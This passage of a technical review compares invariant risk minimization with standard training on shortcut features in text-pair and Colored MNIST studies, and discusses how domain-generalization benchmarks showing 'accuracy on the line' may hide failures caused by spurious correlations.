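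IRM's advantage shrinks from 100 points to between 1 and 3, and for word overlap it is well within the variation between runs. IRM can also lose more accuracy than it gains, as when it lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.4% on examples where the wording of the second sentence gave the right answer. On two separate test sets built to expose such shortcuts, it did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

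The second step can usefully be compared with Grunenwald and colleagues' label-generated shortcut, because in both the shortcut agrees with the label 80% of the time on average. Yet IRM gained 4 points on the real sentence pairs and 38 to 58 points in the study with flipped labels. A likely reason is that the meaning of the text predicted the label better in the real sentence pairs. A model trained without the markers was right about 89% of the time on those pairs, so meaning was already a better guide than the marker, and ERM was less likely to rely on the marker. With 20% of the labels flipped, the meaning of the text could agree with the recorded label at most 80% of the time. The studies also differ in their tasks and in whether they fine-tuned the encoder, so the flipped labels may not explain the whole difference.

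*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar case on another version of Colored MNIST. With 2,000 training images, ERM reached 90.0% under a shifted colour relation, leaving little room for improvement, and IRM reached 91.0%. With 500 images, ERM scored 69.0% and IRM 72.0%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

Dranker and colleagues looked at three conditions more closely:

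- **How many examples contain the shortcut:** IRM did better as this share rose. When few examples contain it, the penalty has little evidence that it is unstable.
- **How strong the shortcut is:** ERM got worse as the shortcut became more predictive in training. IRM held up better, but on natural shortcuts it also declined.
- **How much data there is:** With natural shortcuts, ERM was better on small training sets. For word overlap, IRM was ahead only at the largest size.

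Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, likewise found that IRM can fail badly when the spurious correlation is very strong. When Dranker and colleagues tested these conditions, some IRM runs also ended with near-chance accuracy even on the training data, which looks like the collapse to a constant output. Such runs are easy to spot without test data.

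### Benchmarks on which the shortcut still helps

All of these experiments make the shortcut misleading at test time, but in natural data its relation to the label may change without becoming harmful. If Colored MNIST had a test domain where colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, a model that followed colour would be 80% accurate there, while one that used only the digit would be 75% accurate. The digit-only model would do better only if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time. A benchmark with the 80% test domain would therefore rank ERM above a perfectly invariant model, even though the relation between colour and label had changed.

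Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this problem. Their evidence is that, across many trained models, those with higher accuracy in the training domains also tend to have higher accuracy in the test domain, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*.

In the same example, models that use colour more are more accurate in training. If colour agrees 80% of the time in the new domain, they are more accurate there too, so the line slopes upwards. If it agrees only 10% of the time, they are less accurate there and the line slopes downwards.

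Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show it. To find better test data, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an established correlation.

If they are right, a tie between IRM and ERM on such a benchmark is weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a harmful shortcut, though it does show that IRM brought no gain in those domains. The argument does not explain every weak result. In NICO the test backgrounds were reversed, yet IRM was only about one point ahead of ERM, less than the standard error of either method.

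In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which the line slopes the other way. They found such groups in data that show accuracy on the line overall, and report that some cover more than half of the test set. Such a search can turn up some examples by chance, but chance would not explain why the groups were also similar in content. Harmful shortcuts may therefore be present in the standard benchmarks after all, with average accuracy hiding the damage.
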